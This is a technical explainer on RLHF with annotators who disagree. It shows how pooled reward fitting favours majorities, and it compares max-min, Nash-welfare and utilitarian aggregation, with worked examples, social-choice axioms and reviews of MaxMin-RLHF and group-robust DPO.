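# Egalitarian and Nash-welfare alternatives to averaging in reinforcement learning from human feedback

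## What ordinary RLHF does when groups of annotators disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on the choices people, called annotators, make between pairs of responses. Developers use it because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to explain what makes an answer good. The usual version combines all the annotators' choices into one score and trains the model to earn a high one. This works well enough when annotators mostly agree. When groups of annotators want different things, using a single score usually favors the larger group.

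One family of proposals learns a separate score for each group, then trains one model using an explicit rule to balance them. Max-min (or egalitarian) training maximises the value to the worst-off group, while Nash welfare training maximises the product of the groups' values. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) built and tested a max-min system. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) developed statistical theory for both rules, mainly Nash welfare. People often call what these proposals replace "averaging", but that word is somewhat ambiguous.

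### The three steps of RLHF

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a standard pipeline that begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good responses. This produces the reference policy. A policy is the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

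Next comes reward fitting. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and choose one. The developer assumes that each response $y$ has a hidden reward $r(y)$, and that the rewards govern the choices through the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The developer then adjusts a reward model, typically a language model that outputs a single number, until this formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

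The last step is policy training. The developer looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the KL term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without this KL penalty, a policy can drift towards responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. The best policy has a simple form: it multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If every response to a prompt has the same reward, the policy stays where it started.

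### What one reward learns from several groups

Nothing in the reward-fitting step records who made a choice. Suppose that group $u$ supplies a share $\eta(u)$ of the choices and prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p_u$. In the pooled data, $y_1$ then wins a fraction

$$p = \sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u$$

of the time. The fitting loss for a predicted probability $q$ is $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = p$. So the fit pulls the prediction towards the mixture of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by size. Chakraborty and colleagues prove this for any number of groups.

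If four fifths of the annotators pick $y_1$ 90% of the time and the other fifth pick it 10% of the time, the pooled rate is 74%, which matches no annotator's preference. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes the pooled reward as the utility of a "mythical" representative user, which seems about right.

With more than two responses, a single reward usually cannot match all the pooled probabilities exactly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows why: a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is not in general a Bradley-Terry model. The ranking is still predictable if data is unlimited and the reward can take any value. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the pooled reward then orders responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance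 of beating the alternatives.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent systems discard even more information by keeping only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting a model. In the example above, a 74% preference for $y_1$ would enter the data only as a win for $y_1$.

### Averaging choices and averaging rewards

A developer could instead learn each group's reward separately and add the rewards. This is also averaging, but it can give the opposite answer.

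*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a case with two groups. An option is worth 1 to 70% of people and −10 to the other 30%, and the alternative is worth 0 to everyone. The option's average reward is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, which is worse than the alternative, but the pooled choices favour it. The 70% pick it 73% of the time, which alone makes up 51% of all choices. The other 30% cannot bring the total below that, because their probability of picking the option cannot fall below zero. Even if they valued it at −1,000, the reward fitted to the pooled choices would still be positive.

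Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a company that trains a chatbot to advise on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled feedback therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

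Pooling can treat the worst-off group better than a sum of rewards would. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equal groups and three lengths of summary. One group values long, medium and short summaries at 4, 1 and 0. Another values them at 0, 1 and 4. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short each average 4/3 and medium averages 1, so the sum of rewards favours an extreme. Pooled choices narrowly favour medium, which wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either rival. Shirali and colleagues criticise pooling for this, as the promotion of mediocrity. But a max-min rule would also choose medium, since it is the only length that leaves no group at zero.

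They also found that the two averages gave different results on real survey data. Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When rewards were estimated for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, the pooled ranking's top answer was only the second or third preference of each group, while a different answer had the highest average reward. A modest change in which alternatives appeared in the comparisons was enough to change the pooled winner, and more data would not fix this.

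A developer also cannot recover the average reward afterwards from anonymous choices because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, two populations can produce identical win rates while differing in their total reward. To compute the sum, the developer needs some record of who made each choice and must decide how to weight the groups. Shirali and colleagues weight each person equally, so larger groups have more influence on the sum, whereas Zhong and colleagues weight each group equally.

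### Group values and a three-response example

A *group value* is the average reward that a policy's responses earn under one group's reward function. A *welfare function* combines the group values into one number to maximise. The *utilitarian objective* maximises their sum or average. A policy is *Pareto efficient* when no other available policy is better for at least one group and worse for none.

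Zhong and colleagues use a small example to show how the choice of welfare function can matter. Half the population values responses A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1.

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Lowest value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the pooled data every comparison is an even split, because the two groups' preferences cancel out. The fitted reward is therefore the same for A, B and C, as it would be if everyone were indifferent between them. Fitting a separate reward for each group does not break the tie by itself, because the two rewards sum to 1 for every response. Pareto efficiency does not break it either, since all three responses are efficient: switching from any one to another makes one group worse off. Max-min and Nash welfare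 both pick B.

Zhong and colleagues restrict this part of their theory to policies that always give the same response to the same prompt. In the example, a language model could instead answer A half the time and C half the time, which gives each group an average of 1/2 and ties with B under both rules. Preferring B to this mixture requires a further reason, such as a dislike of leaving individual users with nothing.

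The harm from pooling here depends on the reference policy. Zhong and colleagues warn that sampling noise or arbitrary tie-breaking may push a pooled system to A or C. With a perfectly flat reward, though, the KL penalty keeps the trained policy at the reference policy. If the reference policy gives each response a third of the time, both groups already get 1/2. If it gives A 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly, group 1 gets 0.85 and group 2 gets 0.15, and pooled training leaves that gap in place.

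### How much a group loses, and whether the loss is impossible to avoid

Chakraborty and colleagues offer a general result, their Theorem 1, under the name of an impossibility result. They define a group's alignment gap as the score of the best policy for that group alone, minus the score of the pooled policy, with both scores taken under the group's own reward and after the KL penalty. The theorem gives a lower bound:

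$$\text{gap}_u \ge c \, \epsilon \, [1-\eta(u)], \qquad \text{where } c = \frac{\lambda_\psi}{L_\pi (8 \beta D)^2}$$

Here $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the choices and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are. With two groups and one pair of responses, $\epsilon$ is the difference between the groups' probabilities of choosing the first response. With more groups, it is the distance from group $u$ to some comparison group minus the largest distance from any remaining group to that comparison group. The factor $c$ depends on $\lambda_\psi$ and $D$, which describe the features that the reward model uses; on $L_\pi$, which limits how steeply log-probabilities can change; and on $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty. The guaranteed loss grows as a group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share shrinks.

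The proof starts from the pooled choice probabilities, which are a mixture and so differ from the group's own by at least $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$. Because choice probabilities change at a limited rate as the reward's parameters change, the pooled parameters must also be some distance from the group's. The gap in policy scores then grows with the square of that distance. In the final line, Chakraborty and colleagues square the constants but not $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$, although their argument as written supports only the squared version. Squaring this factor keeps the direction of the result but makes the factor smaller. With $\epsilon$ at 0.5 and a share of 20%, it falls from 0.4 to 0.16.

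The word "impossibility" is harder to defend, because the comparison is with a policy made for one group alone, and any shared policy will fall short of that when groups conflict. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states the standard fact that the best policy for a given reward and KL penalty is unique. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) includes an exact formula for how far any other policy falls short, which is the penalty weight times the KL divergence from the best policy. Two groups whose reward gaps differ have different best policies. A single policy can't match both, so it falls short for at least one group, and a compromise that matches neither falls short for both. This applies to a max-min policy as much as to a pooled one.

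In the A, B, C example, suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the reference policy gives each response a third of the time. A policy made for group 1 scores 0.58 for that group after the penalty. The pooled policy is the reference policy, which scores 0.50. The max-min policy is also the reference policy, because the two group values always sum to 1 and no policy can lift the lower one above 1/2. Under either method, each group scores 0.08 less than it would with a policy made for that group.

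Only the part of Theorem 1 about groups' shares of the data still holds. A pooled reward weights groups by how many choices they supplied, so a group can lose more merely because the developer recruited fewer of its members. The max-min objective does not use these shares, which is a better argument for it than the claim that alignment with a single reward is impossible.

Some of the loss could also be avoided without hurting the majority, because groups with different preferences don't always conflict. In a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, Chakraborty and colleagues used preference data on film reviews in which 80% of the choices favoured positive sentiment and 20% favoured brevity. Neither group cared about the other's criterion. The policy trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. A review can easily be both positive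 and short, so pooling the preferences made the minority worse off without benefiting the majority.

### Reward-model accuracy as a minority shrinks

Chakraborty and colleagues measured the effect on the reward model directly, in larger experiments built around Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model. They used GPT-4 in place of human annotators. For one group, they instructed it to choose the response that an elementary school student could easily understand, and for the other, the response that only a PhD student in the field could understand. They then fitted a single reward model to mixtures of the two groups and tested how often it predicted each group's choices.

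| Ratio of majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Plain mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

Most of the drop in the reward model's accuracy for the minority happens at small imbalances. At a majority-to-minority ratio of 2:1, the model already predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than chance, and by 10:1 it is wrong about them 58% of the time. Over the whole range, accuracy rises by about five points for the majority and falls by 28 for the minority.

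These annotators are simulated, follow opposed instructions, and are probably much more consistent than any real group of people. But evidence from human annotators supports the same conclusion. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, cites earlier annotation studies in which models captured the majority's preferences well but systematically mispredicted minority annotators.

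A developer could easily miss the problem. The last column of the table falls as the minority shrinks because it counts the two groups equally, but a test set drawn in the same proportions as the training data would weight them by size. Accuracy on such a test set would be 0.689 at 10:1, marginally higher than the 0.686 at 1:1.

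## Choosing a welfare function and fixing the reward scale

A developer who keeps a separate reward for each group still has to decide how to combine the group values. Zhong and colleagues take their candidates from the isoelastic family, a set of welfare functions with one adjustable parameter, $\alpha$. For positive group values $v_1, \dots, v_M$,

$$W_\alpha(v) = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m v_m^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha} \text{ for } \alpha \le 1,\ \alpha \ne 0, \qquad W_0(v) = \left(\prod_m v_m\right)^{1/M}$$

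At $\alpha = 1$, $W_\alpha$ is the arithmetic mean, the utilitarian objective. At $\alpha = 0$, it is the geometric mean, or Nash welfare. As $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity, $W_\alpha$ approaches the lowest group value, the max-min objective.

Suppose a developer must choose exactly one of three policies and cannot randomise between them.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Product | Lowest value |
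|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

A has the highest sum, B the highest Nash welfare and C the highest minimum. For other values of $\alpha$, A has the highest welfare when $\alpha$ is above about 0.52, B when it is between −1 and about 0.52, and C when it is below −1.

### The axioms that separate the rules

In *Cardinal Welfarism*, Moulin derives the family from a few requirements. *Symmetry* means that only the values matter, not who receives them, so (10, 1) is as good as (1, 10). He also requires that a group with the same value under two policies not affect the choice between them. Together with continuity, these conditions make welfare equivalent to a sum $\sum_m g(v_m)$, with the same increasing function $g$ for every group. If multiplying all the values by the same positive number must also leave the ranking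 unchanged, $g$ has to be a power or a logarithm.

The *Pigou-Dalton transfer principle* then restricts the powers. It requires that a transfer from a better-off group to a worse-off one not lower welfare if it narrows the gap and keeps the total fixed. This rules out the sum of squares, which ranks (11, 0) above (10, 1), and every other power above 1. The ordinary sum passes because it scores (10, 1) and (8, 3) equally. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter version, which the sum fails because such a transfer must raise welfare.

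Two further axioms concern how the developer measures the values. *Independence of individual zeros* means that adding a different constant to each group's values leaves the choice unchanged, and within the family only the sum has this property. *Independence of individual scales* means that multiplying each group's values by its own positive number leaves the choice unchanged, and only Nash welfare has this one. Max-min has neither. The example shows all of this:

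| Change to the values | Sum picks | Nash picks | Max-min picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
| Add 10 to every value | A | A | C |
| Triple group 2's values | C | B | B |
| Add 6 to group 2's values only | A | A | A |

Allowing lotteries would change some of these entries. For instance, with 6 added to group 2's values, max-min would select A two thirds of the time and C the rest, which gives both groups an expected value of 8.

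Amartya Sen, in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), treated axioms of this kind as assumptions about which comparisons between people are meaningful. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977) and Kevin Roberts (1980) then worked out which rules are compatible with which assumptions. The sum requires comparing gains, so the developer has to know whether one more unit for group 1 is worth as much as one more for group 2, but not which group is better off. Max-min requires comparing levels, so the developer has to know which group is worse off, but not by how much. Nash welfare requires neither, because it compares proportional changes. Under Nash welfare, halving one group's value is acceptable only if another group's value at least doubles. These proportions are meaningful only if each group's scale has a meaningful zero.

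### The argument for the sum

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose that each person and a social planner have preferences that follow expected utility theory, so that each values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. Suppose also that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. Then, as Mongin (1994) states the theorem, the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. The indifference condition makes the planner's utility depend only on the individual utilities. Since all these utilities average over lotteries, the function that links them must be linear.

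Neither max-min nor Nash welfare is linear, so adopting either means rejecting one of Harsanyi's premises. In a 1967 reply to Harsanyi, the economist Peter Diamond rejected the premise that the planner should follow expected utility theory. Suppose only one of two people can have some benefit, so the possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A planner who follows expected utility theory and finds these equally good must also be indifferent between either of them and a coin toss. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both people a chance. Max-min also ranks the coin toss higher when it is applied to group values, because these average over a policy's random responses and the toss therefore gives each person 1/2.

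Fan and colleagues would give up a different premise. They compare a policy that yields (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half with a policy that always gives each user slightly less than 1/2. They prefer the steady policy because every run of the random one leaves one user with nothing. They get this result by computing welfare for each run and then averaging across runs. The same method would favour response B over an even mixture of A and C in Zhong and colleagues' three-response example. However, both users have a higher average value under the random policy, so a developer who chooses the steady one overrides a preference that both users share.

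According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), Sen thought Harsanyi's results had little relevance to social ethics, because the utilities in the theorem represent people's choices between lotteries and may not measure how well off anyone is. Mongin argues that at least one of Sen's main objections can be answered, though he leaves several questions of interpretation open.

The theorem fits RLHF even less well because annotators choose between two definite responses, never between lotteries. The average fitted reward therefore need not match how they would rank lotteries. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) points out that the theorem also does not determine the weights. A developer could triple a group's rewards, divide its weight by three and get the same social ranking. The theorem's premises therefore do not by themselves justify adding fitted rewards with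 equal weights.

### The argument for the worst-off

Harsanyi also argued from impartiality. In a passage quoted in *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he reasons that someone with an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place would judge a society by the mean of its members' utilities. John Rawls reached a different conclusion from a similar thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In it, people choose principles for their society without knowing what position they will occupy and with no basis for assigning probabilities to the positions. Because the choice binds them for life and some positions could be intolerable, Rawls thought they should make the worst position as good as possible.

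The disagreement is partly about whether ignorance justifies equal probabilities and partly about what is at stake. If the worst outcome is only mildly bad, giving up large gains elsewhere to improve it looks excessive. That seems true of most chatbot responses, since a summary slightly longer than the reader wanted is not intolerable. Rawls was also writing about a society's basic institutions, and he measured people's positions by "primary goods". Moulin describes these as goods, such as food, health, education and self-respect, that substitute for a direct measure of welfare. A fitted reward is a very different quantity. Rawls's argument probably supports max-min RLHF best where a bad response could seriously harm someone, as with medical or legal advice.

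Plain max-min also has a technical flaw, because it ranks (4, 4) and (4, 9) equally. Sen proposed a refinement, now known as leximin, which compares the second-lowest values when the lowest are tied, and so on. Moulin notes that leximin is the only rule that satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle and keeps the same ranking when any increasing transformation, even a nonlinear one, is applied equally to everyone's values. But no formula that turns the values into a single number can represent leximin, so a developer who needs one number to maximise has to use the plain minimum or approximate leximin with a very negative $\alpha$.

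### The argument for the product

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain by cooperating. He set each person's utility to zero at the outcome where they do not cooperate, left the scale of each utility free, and allowed agreements that use lotteries. He then imposed three conditions on a solution:

- No other available outcome is better for both people.
- If the situation is symmetric, both people get the same.
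- If some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same.

Only the outcome with the largest product of gains satisfies all three conditions. To prove this, Nash rescales the utilities so that this outcome becomes (1, 1). No available outcome can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because mixing such an outcome with (1, 1) would give a larger product. All available outcomes therefore fit inside a symmetric square with one side along the line where the sum is 2. If the whole square were available, the first two conditions would select (1, 1), and removing the unavailable parts cannot change that choice.

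This argument concerns what two equally skilled bargainers would agree to, which isn't obviously the same as what is fair. In *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979), Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura derived the product as an ethical rule for any number of people from conditions on how a society should rank its options. They also changed the zero point from a failure to agree to a state about as bad for everyone as anyone could imagine.

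Moulin's example of a shared radio shows more clearly why someone might want to maximize the product. Each person in a room likes exactly one of five stations, and a manager has to divide up the time. Maximizing the sum gives all the time to the most popular station. Max-min gives each station a fifth of the time, even if one of them has a single fan. Maximizing the product gives each station time in proportion to its number of fans, but only if the manager multiplies one value per person. If the manager multiplied one value per group of fans, as Zhong and colleagues do, the product would also divide the time equally.

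Moulin favors different rules in different cases. He finds proportional shares sensible for musical taste, but he would see the point of equal time if each station carried news from a different listener's home town. If he could rescue only one of five sinking boats, he would choose the one with the most people, which maximizes the sum. For a developer, the right rule therefore depends on whether the reward represents a taste, a need or something closer to lives saved, and the same model may well have to handle all three.

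### What fitted rewards leave undetermined

Each of these rules relies on the values having a meaningful zero, a meaningful scale, or both. Rewards fitted to pairwise choices have neither. As Liu and colleagues explain, the choices determine only the differences between rewards, so a developer can add 6 to every reward for group 2 and fit the choices just as well. In the example, this makes max-min select A instead of C. A constant that the data cannot determine can therefore change both the policy that max-min RLHF produces and the group it treats as worst-off.

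Zhong and colleagues set the zero point of the reward scale by adding a fixed constant $C_0$, large enough to make all the values positive, to every group's reward. Nash welfare needs this because a product of negative values would be meaningless. They acknowledge that different constants may lead to different policies, and their guarantees hold only for the constant chosen.

When the constant $C_0$ is large compared with the values, $\log(C_0 + v)$ is close to $\log C_0 + v/C_0$, so maximising the product is nearly the same as maximising the sum. In the three-policy example, any constant above 4 changes the policy with the highest Nash welfare from B to A. Kaneko and Nakamura's zero would have a similar effect in RLHF if the worst imaginable response had a reward far below all the realistic ones.

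Adding a constant also undermines the main reason for choosing Nash welfare. Zhong and colleagues favour it because no group can dominate merely by having rewards on a larger scale. In the example, Nash welfare picks A after the developer adds 10 to everyone's values. But if group 2's rewards triple before the developer adds the 10, the values become (20, 13), (16, 19) and (14, 22), and Nash welfare picks C. Nash welfare is independent of scale only when each group's zero is fixed in a way that does not depend on the scale.

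The scale of a group's fitted rewards depends on how consistently its annotators choose. If group 2's annotators picked the better of two responses 95% of the time instead of 73%, the fitted reward gap would triple. Tripling all of group 2's reward gaps in this way would triple its values and change the option with the highest sum from A to C.

People might choose more consistently because they care more, or because they read more carefully or had clearer instructions. Disagreement within a group can also make the fitted reward gap smaller than the members' average. If half of a group's members have a reward gap of 3 and the other half are indifferent, the group picks the better response about 73% of the time. The fitted gap is then about 1, although the members' average is 1.5.

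Aouad and colleagues assume that everyone's choices contain the same amount of random noise, so they treat consistency and strength of preference as equivalent. They therefore criticise pooled fitting for giving too little weight to the people who choose most consistently. That criticism is right if those people have more at stake, but if they are only more careful, adding the rewards gives them too much influence. Max-min can instead give too much influence to careless annotators, because once the developer has fixed a zero, a group of them will tend to have small values and so look worse off than it is.

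### Measuring gains from the reference policy

A developer can fix the zero by measuring each group's gain over the reference policy, $V_u(\pi) - V_u(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $V_u$ is the value to group $u$. Any constant in the group's reward then cancels. Zhong and colleagues describe this kind of correction in an appendix, with a separate zero for each group and the condition that every group ends up above its own zero. The reference policy then serves as Nash's outcome without cooperation. If the developer maximises the product of these gains, neither the zero nor the scale of a group's reward affects which policy is chosen.

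Measuring gains over the reference policy treats that policy as a fair starting point, which it may not be. Suppose that in the three-policy example the reference policy gives group 1 a value of 3 and group 2 a value of 1. The gains are then (7, 0) for A, (3, 2) for B and (1, 3) for C. Max-min now picks B, although C has the higher minimum value. Group 1's head start no longer counts, so group 2 gets less help than it would if the developer compared levels. If pretraining had already favoured one group, measuring gains would preserve that advantage. Using the reference policy as the disagreement point is also a strange reading of Nash, because annotators who fail to agree do not necessarily get the reference model; the developer could release something else.

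### Dividing by the best attainable gain

Measuring gains does not fix the reward scale for the sum or for max-min. A developer can fix it by dividing each group's gain by the largest gain that group could have had. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) provide the theory for two people in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, where four axioms determine a single solution that differs from Nash's. They replace Nash's condition about removing options with a requirement that expanding the options in one person's favour should not leave that person worse off. When lotteries are available, their solution gives both people the same fraction of their best attainable gain and makes that fraction as large as possible.

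Taking the zeros in the original example as given, group 1 could gain at most 10 and group 2 at most 4.

| Policy | Group 1's fraction | Group 2's fraction | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Option B now has the highest minimum fraction and C has the highest sum, so group 2 does better under the sum than under max-min. Nash welfare still ranks B first because dividing by a constant does not change its ranking.

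The method assumes that going from nothing to the best available outcome matters equally to every group. Peitler and Schlag, who study a sum of utilities scaled from 0 at each person's worst option to 1 at their best, give an example in which this assumption fails badly. Five children face two options. In the first, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. In the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scaling uses only these two options, each of the four gains a full unit from one extra toy, so the sum favours letting the fifth child die. Adding options in which each of the other children dies corrects the scale, because an extra toy then counts for almost nothing.

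If a developer divides each group's rewards by its largest possible gain over a narrow set of prompts, a group that barely cares which response it gets could count as much as a group with a great deal to lose. The first group's largest gain would be tiny and hard to estimate, and dividing by it would magnify the errors. Widening the set of responses helps only if the reward model is accurate about the extreme ones, for which it usually has the least data.

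The product of gains has the same limitation because it does not respond to scale. If a developer thinks one group has more at stake, as with the low-income students in the college-admissions example, pairwise choices cannot confirm it. The developer would have to find out another way, perhaps by asking people how much a bad answer would harm them.

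## Training one model for the chosen objective

Max-min and Nash welfare both need a separate reward for each group, so the developer first has to decide who belongs to which group. The simplest way is to record each annotator's group when collecting their choices. Zhong and colleagues assume that every choice comes with a group label and that each group's preferences persist across prompts. Asking annotators for their age or country is easy, but people of the same age or country may want different things from a chatbot.

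### Finding groups from the choices

Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups instead, using expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is each annotator's group. The developer picks the number of groups, gives each a starting reward model, and alternates between two steps until the results settle:

1. For each annotator, multiply together the Bradley-Terry probabilities that a reward model gives to that annotator's choices. Do this for every reward model, and assign the annotator to the one with the largest product.
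2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the annotators now assigned to it.

Suppose an annotator has made ten choices, and one reward model gives each of them a probability of 70% while another gives each 50%. The ten choices together are then about 29 times more likely under the first model. With a single choice the ratio would be only 1.4, so the method needs several choices from each person.

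Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on 60 annotators simulated by GPT-4, half from each of two groups. The algorithm sorted all of them correctly within four rounds, and results were similar for three pairs of groups. This was a fairly easy test, since the groups were equal in size and the algorithm started with the correct number of groups.

With real annotators, the developer doesn't know how many groups there are. If there are three and the developer asks for two, the algorithm has to merge some people who disagree, and their shared reward has all the problems of pooling. If the developer asks for more groups, each reward is fitted to fewer choices. Even with the right number, step 2 pools the choices within each group, so any disagreement there is lost. Max-min training then protects the worst-off group, which may not contain the worst-off person.

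Small groups are a problem for max-min because it ignores group size. A group of five careless annotators counts as much as a group of 5,000. If the small group's fitted values are the lowest, the developer could train the whole model on noise. Zhong and colleagues list uncertainty about group membership as an open problem.

### The MaxMin-RLHF loop

Once the rewards are fixed, Chakraborty and colleagues train the policy in rounds. In each round they estimate every group's average reward under the current policy, then update the policy to increase the lowest group's reward minus the KL penalty. They use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small.

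When two groups conflict, the worst-off group keeps changing. Updates that help group 1 eventually make group 2 the worst off, and the next updates then help group 2 at group 1's expense. With small enough steps the policy should stay near a balance, but the algorithm returns the policy from the last round, which may favor whichever group was helped most recently. Convergence proofs for methods like this often cover the average over all rounds instead.

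### Max-min as a weighted sum

The lowest of several values is also the lowest weighted average of them, because the weights can all go on the smallest one. If $\lambda_u$ is the weight on group $u$, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the max-min objective is therefore

$$\max_\pi \min_\lambda \Big[\sum_u \lambda_u V_u(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses Sion's minimax theorem to swap the maximum and the minimum, which is valid because the objective is linear in the weights and concave in the policy's probabilities. After the swap, the inner problem is ordinary RLHF on a weighted sum of rewards, and the outer problem finds the weights that minimize the best achievable score. So the max-min policy is always optimal for some fixed weighted sum of rewards, in which only the groups tied for the lowest value have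 nonzero weight.

The swap can fail if the policy cannot randomise. Suppose three policies give two groups values of (10, 7), (6, 9) and (4, 10), and ignore the KL penalty. The best minimum from a single policy is 7. But with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 every policy scores 8, and no other weights make the best score lower. Choosing the first policy two thirds of the time and the third policy otherwise gives both groups 8, which removes the difference. The weights alone do not identify this mixture, because all three policies tie. A KL penalty breaks the tie by making the best policy for any given weights unique.

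The theorem also treats the policy as a table of probabilities that can be set freely. A language model computes those probabilities from billions of parameters, and the objective isn't concave in those parameters, so the equivalence suggests what training will find but doesn't guarantee it.

Wang and colleagues point out that if one group's reward is lower than the others' for every response, the max-min policy depends largely on that group. In the weighted sum, that group gets all the weight. The zero of a fitted reward is arbitrary, so this could happen by accident.

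### Softening the minimum

A developer can avoid all-or-nothing weights by replacing the minimum with a smooth approximation. Park and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proposed one that Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, reproduce. For $N$ groups with rewards $r_i$, it is

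$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{\alpha r_i}\Big).$$

This approaches the mean as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and the minimum as $\alpha$ approaches minus infinity. A small increase in group $i$'s reward counts in proportion to $e^{\alpha r_i}$. If $\alpha$ is −0.3 and two groups have rewards of 6 and 3, the better-off group gets 29% of the weight and the other gets 71%.

Unlike the isoelastic family, this formula works with negative rewards, and adding the same constant to every group's reward leaves its ranking unchanged. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 can change the ranking, because it has the same effect as multiplying $\alpha$ by 10. The developer therefore has to choose $\alpha$ to suit the scale of the rewards.

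### Group-robust preference optimisation

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do without a separate reward model. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the fact that the best policy for a reward also reveals that reward, up to a constant for each prompt:

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

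Direct preference optimisation (DPO) expresses the reward in terms of the policy and puts it into the Bradley-Terry formula, so the developer can train the policy directly to predict annotators' choices. Ordinary DPO minimises the average prediction loss, while the group-robust version minimises the loss of the worst-predicted group. The latter draws one annotator's choice from the data and multiplies the weight of that annotator's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss. It then rescales all the weights and uses the group's new weight to set the size of the training step.

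A group can have a high loss because its choices are inconsistent, even if the model serves it well. The lowest possible loss is about 0.20 for a group that picks the better response 95% of the time, and 0.58 for one that does so only 73% of the time. The algorithm could therefore keep favouring the less consistent group long after learning all it can from that group's choices.

The method also puts the group's name in the prompt, so the model can give each group a different answer. A flexible enough model can then fit every group without a trade-off, and as Ramesh and colleagues note, the robust objective has the same best policy as the ordinary one. Reweighting helps only when limited data or capacity makes the model learn some groups worse than others, which is a different problem from finding one answer for people who disagree.

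The main experiment in "Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF" trained Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a variant of DPO with a squared loss. Averaged over five runs, robust training lowered the worst country's loss, raised the worst country's accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries. However, the experiment treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, which removed all disagreement within countries before training. The paper also reports no significant advantage for the method when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

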